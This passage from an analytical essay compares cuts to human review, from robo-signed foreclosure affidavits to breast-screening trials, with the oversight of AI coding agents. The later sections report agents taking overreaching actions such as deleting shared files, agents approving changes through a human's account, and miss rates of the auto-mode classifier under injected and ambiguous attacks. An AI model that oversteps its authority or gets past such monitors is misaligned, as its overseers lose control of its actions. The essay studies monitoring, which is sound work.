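In 2010, about 2.9 million American properties received foreclosure filings, several times as many as before the housing crash. In states where a court has to approve a foreclosure, the company collecting the mortgage payments could usually win without a trial if an employee signed an affidavit swearing that they had personally checked the debt. This affidavit was the human review. The law required one for every case, but the companies didn't hire enough people to read the files.

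Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. At that rate, he had at most about a minute for each. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court considered one of his affidavits, which he had signed without personal knowledge of its contents and without a notary present. Other large lenders had similar arrangements, and people began to call the practice robo-signing.

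Every such affidavit was false in saying that the signer knew the facts, but the borrower may still have owed the money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators published their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, for which they had examined about 2,800 files at 14 companies. The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, and the regulators found only a limited number of foreclosures that shouldn't have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was bankrupt or in the armed forces. The regulators didn't fully check the payment histories, though, so they could have missed people who appeared to be behind only because a company had recorded their payments wrongly.

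The lenders kept signing but stopped reading the files, so judges went on trusting a check that no longer took place. The lenders did not measure the error rate or ask the courts for permission to check only a sample. If nearly all the files were right, Deming's rule might have justified reading none of them, at least if it counted only the lender's losses and not the homeowner's.

An outsider, a volunteer lawyer in Maine, exposed this by questioning Stephan under oath, and within weeks of the news several lenders suspended foreclosures. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC for the same practice in 2006, but the company continued, presumably because the penalty was small compared with the cost of reading every file. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which required signers to review the facts they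 swore to. Borrowers who had lost their homes received about $1,480 each.

### Breast screening in Sweden: a cut that researchers tested first

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce the work. Between 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to the usual double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

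Lång and colleagues (2023) published the first results, and Hernström and colleagues (2025) published the full screening results. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

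Some tumours would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that the readers missed fewer dangerous ones. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They are the nearest thing in screening to an escaped error, although some start to grow only after the screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the system if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

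This is by far the strongest causal evidence in the five cases, because the trial randomly assigned which women had less human reading. But a person still looked at every image, so the trial didn't test letting low-risk cases through unread. The 44% counts readings and doesn't measure how long they took. And because the software both sorted the images and marked them, the trial can't separate the effect of fewer readings from the effect of better-informed ones. It is quite possible that losing second readings did some harm and the marks more than made up for it.

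### Coverage, depth and who paid

| Case | What gave way | Evidence before the cut | Who bore the loss | What reversed or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat plants | Depth | Pilot plants, mostly near the old speed | Workers at one plant studied; customers uncertain | A court, in part |
| Boeing | Coverage | Disputed defect counts | Passengers and airlines, later Boeing | The FAA |
| Cigna | Depth | None made public | Patients | Lawsuits, undecided in March 2025 |
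| Foreclosure | Depth | None made public | Borrowers and courts | A lawyer's questions, then settlements |
| Breast screening | Coverage, by dropping most second readings | A randomised trial | No extra loss found | Not needed |

Checks became less thorough where someone outside the organisation required one for every item. Federal law requires inspection of each carcass, Cigna needed a doctor's name on each refusal, and courts required an affidavit in each case. Boeing and the Swedish researchers had more freedom to change which items people checked, so they had people check fewer items instead.

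The search model can't explain a check of 1.2 seconds, which is shorter than the start-up time. A check that short is useful only for satisfying a rule. An organisation short of reviewers can therefore meet any rule that counts reviews without finding anything. Some American rules limit the workload itself, such as the cap on how many cell samples a cytology worker may screen in a day, but the law on scanning shipping containers requires full coverage.

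The division of losses explains some cases better than others. Cigna and the mortgage companies gained from shallow review while patients and borrowers bore most of the harm, as the model of the firm's loss and the full loss would predict. Boeing is harder to fit because it cut inspections even though a serious defect can cost an aircraft maker billions. It may have done so because less waiting helped the production schedule immediately, while a loose panel might not be discovered for years, if ever.

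The public record does not show an organisation in any of the four troubled cases restoring review because its own data had revealed more errors. A union, a regulator, reporters or a lawyer had to intervene. One would expect this if cutting review also means that fewer errors are recorded, although companies that quietly corrected themselves would leave less of a public record.

### The cuts that nobody investigated

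That last problem affects the whole comparison, because investigators arrive after an accident, a leak or a complaint. A collection of famous cases will therefore contain far more harmful cuts than harmless ones, and nobody can work out from it how often a cut in review does harm. Boeing's quality chief, for example, had come from the car industry, where he had seen factories simplify the work until they needed fewer inspections. If no disaster followed, a Senate committee had no reason to write a memo about those factories.

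The record also leaves out some harmful cuts. A patient who pays a bill that an insurer wrongly refused to cover, or a borrower who never learns that the bank misplaced a payment, doesn't start an investigation either. Without one lawyer's questions in Maine, the affidavits might have gone unread for years longer. The missing cases therefore include both harmless cuts and cuts whose damage nobody could see, and there is no obvious way to tell which are more common.

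Official trials can be selective in the other direction. The pork plants that ran faster had volunteered and had clean records, so their results are probably better than an average plant's would be. MASAI largely avoids both problems because it set its measure of harm before the results were in and compared similar women over the same period.

A firm with AI agents could copy that design fairly cheaply. The retailer could pick half its claims at random, reduce review on only those, and have an auditor recheck a sample from both halves without knowing which half each claim came from. With a 2% error rate, it would need to audit several thousand claims to detect a moderate rise in errors that get past review. At $2 a check, the audit would cost less than the $10,000 a week the retailer would save by permanently halving review.

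## How much of agents' work people review now

The best data on human review of AI agents come from programming, because coding tools log every approval prompt and code-hosting sites record who reviewed each change. These records show how often people check an agent's work and how long that takes, but rarely how many errors people miss.

### Approval prompts

The AI company Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code, which runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. In early 2026 it asked the user before each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it during about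 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

Anthropic thinks experienced users now let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention than approving every step, since most steps are harmless. On Anthropic's API, the service that other companies use to build agents on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

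People may instead be reviewing less as they get used to the agent. Once they turn off approval prompts, they can object to an action only by interrupting. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, so interrupting 9% of turns could still mean fewer interventions per action. The study shows that people move from approving actions to watching the agent, but it didn't count errors, so it can't show whether they still catch as many.

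Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

Many users also chose to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

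Like any approval rate, the 97% can't show whether people are careless. The comparison with plans is more informative but imperfect. A user may reject a good plan because they want something different, while personal preference rarely matters when the agent asks to run a test. Reading the plan is also a better use of time, since one decision covers much of what the agent does next.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

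Anthropic used a seeded error to measure how much people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

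Only 13.6% of the testers refused. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

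If a person as attentive as the testers had checked the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the share of commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to catch too, although the 5% figure is based on only six refusals.

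Testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The rarity of dangerous commands probably lowered testers' detection throughout the session. Habit is the obvious explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click quickly.

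The 13.6% may not apply to developers at work, because the testers were in an environment set up for the study and had no files or customers of their own to lose. Someone whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic also published the result to support making the automated reviewer the default, in the post announcing that change. The post doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The gap is so large that people would probably still do worse than the automated reviewer in a fairer test, though perhaps by a much smaller margin.

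The programmer Simon Willison took a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that constant prompts wear people down and that the automated reviewer is the better option, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

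Data from real sessions also favour the automated reviewer, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

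#### What a prompt has to prevent

Prompting for every action is hard to justify, even if real developers do several times better than the testers. Suppose a developer costs $90 an hour and spends four seconds on each prompt, or 10 cents' worth of time. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a prompt pays for itself only if the expected loss from the action is more than 74 cents. Now suppose 0.8% of actions can do lasting harm and the rest can do none. Prompting for every action then pays for itself only if the expected loss from each potentially harmful action is more than about $92, compared with 74 cents when prompting only for those actions.

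This leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for an answer. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated review produced about 25% more pull requests, although the most eager adopters may have been more productive anyway.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the automated reviewer unless the user or an administrator chose another default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. Probably only a minority of users on these plans now approve every action by hand. People still see the results, though. At Adobe, for example, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries without step-by-step approval, and engineers review the finished changes.

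### How much finished code people review

Estimates of the share of agents' pull requests that a person reviews range from 16% to about 86%. Much of the difference comes from which projects researchers study and whom they count as a reviewer.

The lowest figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which found that a person took part in reviewing about 16% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, and that 61% had no recorded review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the two were reviewed at almost the same rate. The low overall figure therefore probably reflects which projects use agents heavily more than how reviewers treat an agent's work. In those shared projects, however, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling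 it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

Other comparisons do find a gap in review rates. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that, among contributors without special rights in a project, agents' pull requests were less likely to receive outside review, even after allowing for the size of the change and the popularity of the project. In AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a gap of about eight percentage points, which disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people seem to account for most of it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

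The highest figure comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which followed projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged (accepted into their code) had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests.

| Share of pull requests that a person reviewed | Agents' | People's |
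|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | 16% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, same projects | 30% | 31% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, contributors without special rights | 64% | 83% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | about 72% | about 80% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged changes, early 2026 | about 86% | about 86% |

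Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the work. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests have a higher review rate than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and a lower one otherwise. Neither choice is clearly right, because the developer didn't write the code and can catch the agent's mistakes, but is badly placed to notice that the instructions were wrong.

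GitHub's records can also overstate human review because agents often act through people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. In the first half of October 2026, the company merged 263 changes under a rule that someone other than the author must approve each one. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. Any study that counts approvals by account would record all 71 as human review.

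### Waiting time and depth

Agents' pull requests often go through very quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reported that review time was ten times shorter for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, and questioned how deep the reviews were. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 57.7% of accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. Accepted pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, so an average across the two groups describes neither very well.

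When people do review an agent's work, they seem to put in at least as much effort as they do for a person's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, even though projects merged the agents' pull requests faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

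Human review fell at the software company that He and colleagues studied. For a given author and month, changes that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely than other changes to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. The fall therefore doesn't look like special leniency towards AI. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and there were too many changes for the reviewers to handle.

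Waits for review have grown elsewhere too. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Its *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median time to a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) adds that 31.3% more pull requests went through without any review. This increase is relative, so the unreviewed share could have risen from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 53%. Faros reported only measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use, which tends to make effects look larger, and it sells a product for managing the problem. The increases are believable, but their size still needs outside confirmation.

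#### Do reviewers get used to agents?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of people's work in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more generous.

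Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best fits this pattern. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, which weakens their argument. All the agents received updates during the period, and nobody measured the quality of their code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a similar difference between approval of agents' work and people's work, but it used the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

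These findings don't necessarily conflict with the rise in review that Agarwal and colleagues report. People may now be reviewing more of the agents' work but checking each piece less closely.

### Does human code review still pay?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and that time stays the same as automated reviewers improve, while fewer errors are left for a person to find. Monperrus also thinks people are poorly suited to catching subtle faults in long, plausible code and end up approving it because the tests pass. If so, requiring human review would slow development without making the code safer. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally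 responsible.

The paper reviews existing evidence without new measurements, so its claim that the costs now outweigh the benefits is a judgement. Whether a review is worthwhile depends partly on the expected loss from the errors it could catch. As a rough example, suppose a review takes 15 minutes of a $90-an-hour developer's time and catches half of the errors that automated checks have missed. The review costs $22.50, so it pays for itself if those missed errors have an expected loss of more than $45 per change. Changing a button's colour won't reach that figure, but a change to the code that issues refunds might exceed it many times over.

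The main argument for keeping human reviewers is that they notice things the machine doesn't. Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the same flaws when it reviews code as when it writes it, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. Two engineers at the startup told Manji that their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the code they had been sent, such as real data or extreme values. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automated checks had passed. Reading the change on its own, or confirming what the tests already showed, added little. These are only two people at one company, but their answers suggest that a short review that includes an outside check could be worth more than a long read of the code.

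There is also some statistical evidence for keeping human reviewers, though it is hard to interpret. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 68% of agents' pull requests reviewed only by people and 45% of those reviewed only by automated tools. The human reviewers may have improved the changes, or they may have chosen to review the ones they already wanted.

The two sides agree more than Monperrus's title suggests. Both see little value in having a person reread code that has already passed its tests, and both want people to look at dangerous changes. They disagree about how many errors remain in ordinary changes after automated review and how many of those a person would find. None of these studies measured this. A software company could do so by planting errors in finished changes, much as Anthropic planted a command in a prompt.

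### Evidence from outside software

There is much less data from other industries. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions on its API, software engineering made up almost half. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Across all uses, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. That is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement. But Anthropic can't see reviews that customers do later in their own systems.

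People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps and each step is harder to judge, so approving every step costs more. A firm would want more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones if complex tasks go wrong more often and cost no more to check.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much of an AI tool's output regulated firms would need people to check. Ahuja ran four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking names against a list. The goal was to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. Ahuja used half of the cases to set the confidence level below which a person checks an item, then tested that level on the other half.

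| Version of the tool | Accuracy | Share a person must check | Runs that met the 1% goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The tool that needed the most review was also the most accurate, by a small margin. It didn't indicate which answers were doubtful, so a reviewer had no basis for skipping any. At the retailer's prices, reducing review from 100% to 49% would cut the weekly cost of checking from $20,000 to $9,800 without any improvement in the agents.

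The savings are less certain than they look. Errors exceeded the limit three or four times in 20. Stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries of real public filings, it scored 0.52. Most of the other documents were artificial and cleaner than a firm's real paperwork. Ahuja calculated what people would need to check but didn't observe any reviewers.

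### How the predictions compare with the data

The best-supported prediction is that people review a smaller share of the work when it grows faster than the number of reviewers. It fits the company that He and colleagues studied, the contributors with fleets of agents and, less reliably, the Faros data. The public projects in which review recovered between 2025 and 2026 are an exception. Their maintainers could limit their workload by rejecting or ignoring contributions, which is harder for an employee with a target to meet.

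The growth in work doesn't always come from cheaper production, however. At the same company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19 by April 2026, which is the cost of about 13 minutes of a $90-an-hour developer's time. Agents' work was still cheap compared with a careful review, but the gap was not widening in the way Catalini and colleagues assume in their model. The company had no limit on AI spending, so the trend may differ elsewhere.

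Users' behaviour also looks somewhat like the all-or-nothing choice in Deming's rule. Many developers allow a whole category of commands or turn the prompts off, and projects merge most of the agents' work within minutes but review the rest properly. Auto-approval rises steadily with experience, but this is consistent with an all-or-nothing choice because each user could switch at a different time. However, someone tired of clicking would make the same change without weighing any costs, so the pattern is only weak evidence that people follow the rule.

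The queue model fits the evidence less well. It implies that reviewers under pressure should shorten their checks and let more work through unread, which would limit the wait. In Yu and colleagues' data, comments became scarcer, but the wait still more than tripled. In the earlier laboratory experiment on queues, people also kept testing for too long when others were waiting. Reviewers may cut back their checks too little when a backlog builds, or they may review agents' work last.

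Two other predictions remain untested. One is that better agents lead to shorter checks and leave the number of missed errors about the same. The other is that firms review least where customers bear the loss. Testing either would require a count of missed errors, and the available substitutes give conflicting results. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat at the company in He and colleagues' study, while Faros reports that production incidents per pull request more than tripled. But incidents can have causes that no reviewer would have seen in the code.

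## Replacing human reviewers with automated ones

Checks have been expensive because people do them, but an AI model can do them for much less. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested an automated reviewer that allows or blocks a coding agent's commands. The reviewer cost about two cents per task and took about three seconds per decision.

A human check costs the retailer $2 a claim. If an automated check costs two cents, the retailer can screen all 10,000 weekly claims for $200 and have people review only the flagged ones. Customers whose claims aren't flagged get an answer in seconds. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about firms that made a similar switch, describes human approval as the bottleneck once agents work for hours or many run at once.

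### How auto mode decides

The best-documented case is auto mode, the automated reviewer that Anthropic has made the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes it as a middle ground between approval prompts that users stop reading and no approval at all.

In Anthropic's auto mode, many actions skip the automated reviewer. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later. Narrow rules written by the user, such as permission to run one test command, still apply, but auto mode suspends broader rules that would allow almost any command. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer, a second model called the classifier.

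The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a slower second stage examines the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally gets a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job, without a person reviewing the block. Users and employers can mark certain actions as always needing a person. Auto mode also prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached that limit because there was nobody to ask. Now, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

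### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

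An overreaching action, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage can only release actions that the first stopped, so it reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

The value of this trade depends on how often agents overreach and how much harm they do when they overreach. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more overreaching action. If a false alarm costs 10 cents, the second stage is worthwhile only when the average overreaching action does less than about $78 of damage. If each false alarm interrupts a developer and costs $5, that threshold rises to about $3,900.

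The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

#### The August tests and the October extension

By August, Anthropic had found that auto mode did better than the paid testers, and better than manual approval in flagged sessions. The company had also commissioned two outside tests.

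Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo retested it with others that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary work could be quite different.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make agents do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But attempts against the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts even without the automated reviewer. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effect. The results for OpenAI's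 GPT-5.6 Sol are clearer evidence that an automated reviewer helps. Attempts against it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes that system as a separate agent that takes over approval when the coding agent asks to go beyond its usual limits.

After announcing the October extension of auto mode to most other Claude apps, Anthropic also made it the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan, by early December. The published tests cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence of how well the automated reviewer handles other office work.

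### Screening the refund claims

The retailer could instead send every claim its screen flags to a person. Suppose the screen flags 80% of faulty claims and 3% of good ones. Each week it flags 160 of the 200 faulty claims and 294 of the 9,800 good ones, or 454 in total. Reviewers spend three minutes on each flagged claim and catch 70% of the 160 faulty ones, or 112.

cost of screening = 10,000 × $0.02 = $200

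cost of human checks = 454 × $2 = $908

loss prevented = 112 × $120 = $13,440

Compared with no review, the firm gains about $12,300 a week, whereas it lost $3,200 with full human review. It needs 23 reviewer hours instead of 500.

More errors get through than under full human review, 88 a week instead of 60. The screen fails to flag 40 of them, and the reviewers miss the other 48. But the error rate among unflagged claims is only about 0.42%. When the retailer counts everyone's losses, a human check pays for itself at an error rate of 0.95%, so having people check the unflagged claims too would cost more than it saved.

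The retailer could use some of the savings to check the flagged claims more carefully. About 35% of them are wrong, compared with 2% of all claims. At that error rate, the best check under the earlier search model takes about eight minutes and catches 96% of the errors.

| | People check everything | Screen, then 3-minute checks | Screen, then 8-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims people see a week | 10,000 | 454 | 454 |
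| Reviewer hours | 500 | 23 | 61 |
| Escaped errors | 60 | 88 | 46 |
| Firm's weekly result | $3,200 worse | $12,300 better | $15,800 better |
| Weekly result at full loss | $22,000 better | $32,500 better | $43,500 better |

With the longer checks, screening beats full human review in every row. The 96% is probably too high, since some errors may not be visible in the claim file however long someone looks. But errors are no longer rare in the work reviewers see, which might help them do better than the search model predicts.

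Screening also makes review worthwhile for agents that make far fewer errors. With three-minute checks, screening and review together break even at an agent error rate of about 0.12%, compared with 2.38% for full human review. Most of the remaining cost is the time people spend on false alarms.

False alarms can do harm too, because a reviewer who knows a machine has flagged a claim may be inclined to find something wrong with it. If reviewers wrongly overturned a tenth of the good claims the screen flagged, at a cost of $120 each, the weekly gain would fall by about $3,500.

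### If the screen misses more than expected

The retailer assumed that its screen flags 80% of errors. If the true share is s, and everything else stays the same, the firm's weekly gain with three-minute checks is

gain = $16,400 × s − $788

| Share of errors flagged | Errors people catch a week | Firm's weekly gain | Error rate of unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 112 | $12,300 | 0.42% |
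| 50% | 70 | $7,400 | 1.04% |
| 20% | 28 | $2,500 | 1.66% |

Even a poor screen makes money for the retailer, which breaks even if the screen flags about 5% of errors. But if it flags fewer than about 54%, the error rate among unflagged claims rises above 0.95%, and people should check those claims too if everyone's losses count. That rate stays below the retailer's own threshold of 2.38% in every row of the table, so a retailer that counts only its own losses has no reason to add human checks and may not look hard for errors the screen misses.

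#### Independent tests on harder cases

A screen's miss rate can change a lot with the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent should change, how far it should go or how risky the job was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

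The classifier blocked about 30% of harmful actions and 32% of acceptable ones, so it did no better than chance on these requests. Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains far fewer requests like these. If the retailer's screen had the same error rates as the classifier, people would have to check about 3,200 claims a week and the firm would lose $1,600. Claims that depend on a customer's unclear account of what happened may be the closest equivalent to these requests, and they are also the claims where a check matters most.

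Wu and colleagues ran 682 tasks that each carried a risk of harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and 14.8% under auto mode, a modest improvement, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The test doesn't directly measure Anthropic's product, because the agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models and the runs without approval used different agent software.

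The same study suggests that better evidence can help more than stricter rules. Wu and colleagues built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then judges the effects. In Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewer models, this reviewer cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. In the researchers' own agent software, collecting the extra evidence added only about a fifth of a cent per task to model costs. For a refund, the equivalent might be to give the screen the courier's delivery record as well as the customer's account.

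#### Measuring the miss rate

The retailer can't use auto mode's published miss rate to predict how well a screen will work on refund claims. In their clinical-audit study, Chatrath and colleagues chose a review policy, then tested it unchanged on new cases. The retailer could similarly set its flagging threshold using last month's claims and test it on this month's. If it used the same claims for both, the threshold might look good only because the retailer had fitted it to them.

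A sample of ordinary work may contain too few serious errors to measure how often the screen misses them, though. OpenAI deals with this in Codex, its coding agent, by testing safety on partly artificial cases. It uses real internal traffic to measure how often its automated reviewer approves actions that users approved. The retailer could plant errors before the screening step and remove them once the screen has decided. Screening 400 planted errors would cost $8, not counting the work of creating them, and would measure an 80% flagging rate to within about four percentage points. As with tests of human reviewers, the result would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

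### When the screen and the reviewers miss the same errors

The calculation so far assumes that the screen and the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, reviewers catch more of the errors overall. Reviewers would catch 140 errors if they saw every claim. If all 140 were among the 160 that the screen flags, reviewers would still catch them all, instead of 112, and the firm's weekly gain would rise to about $15,700. If the errors missed by the screen and those missed by reviewers overlapped as little as possible, reviewers would catch only 100.

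This happens because the retailer corrects an error only when the screen flags it and a person then confirms it. That arrangement works well when the two reviewers are good at catching the same errors.

However, the remaining errors become harder to find. People who checked the rest of the claims could find 28 of the 40 unflagged errors if their misses were independent of the automated reviewer's, but none if the misses overlapped completely. Anthropic's paid testers showed some sign of overlap, since they refused fewer of the commands that the automated reviewer had allowed than of those it had blocked.

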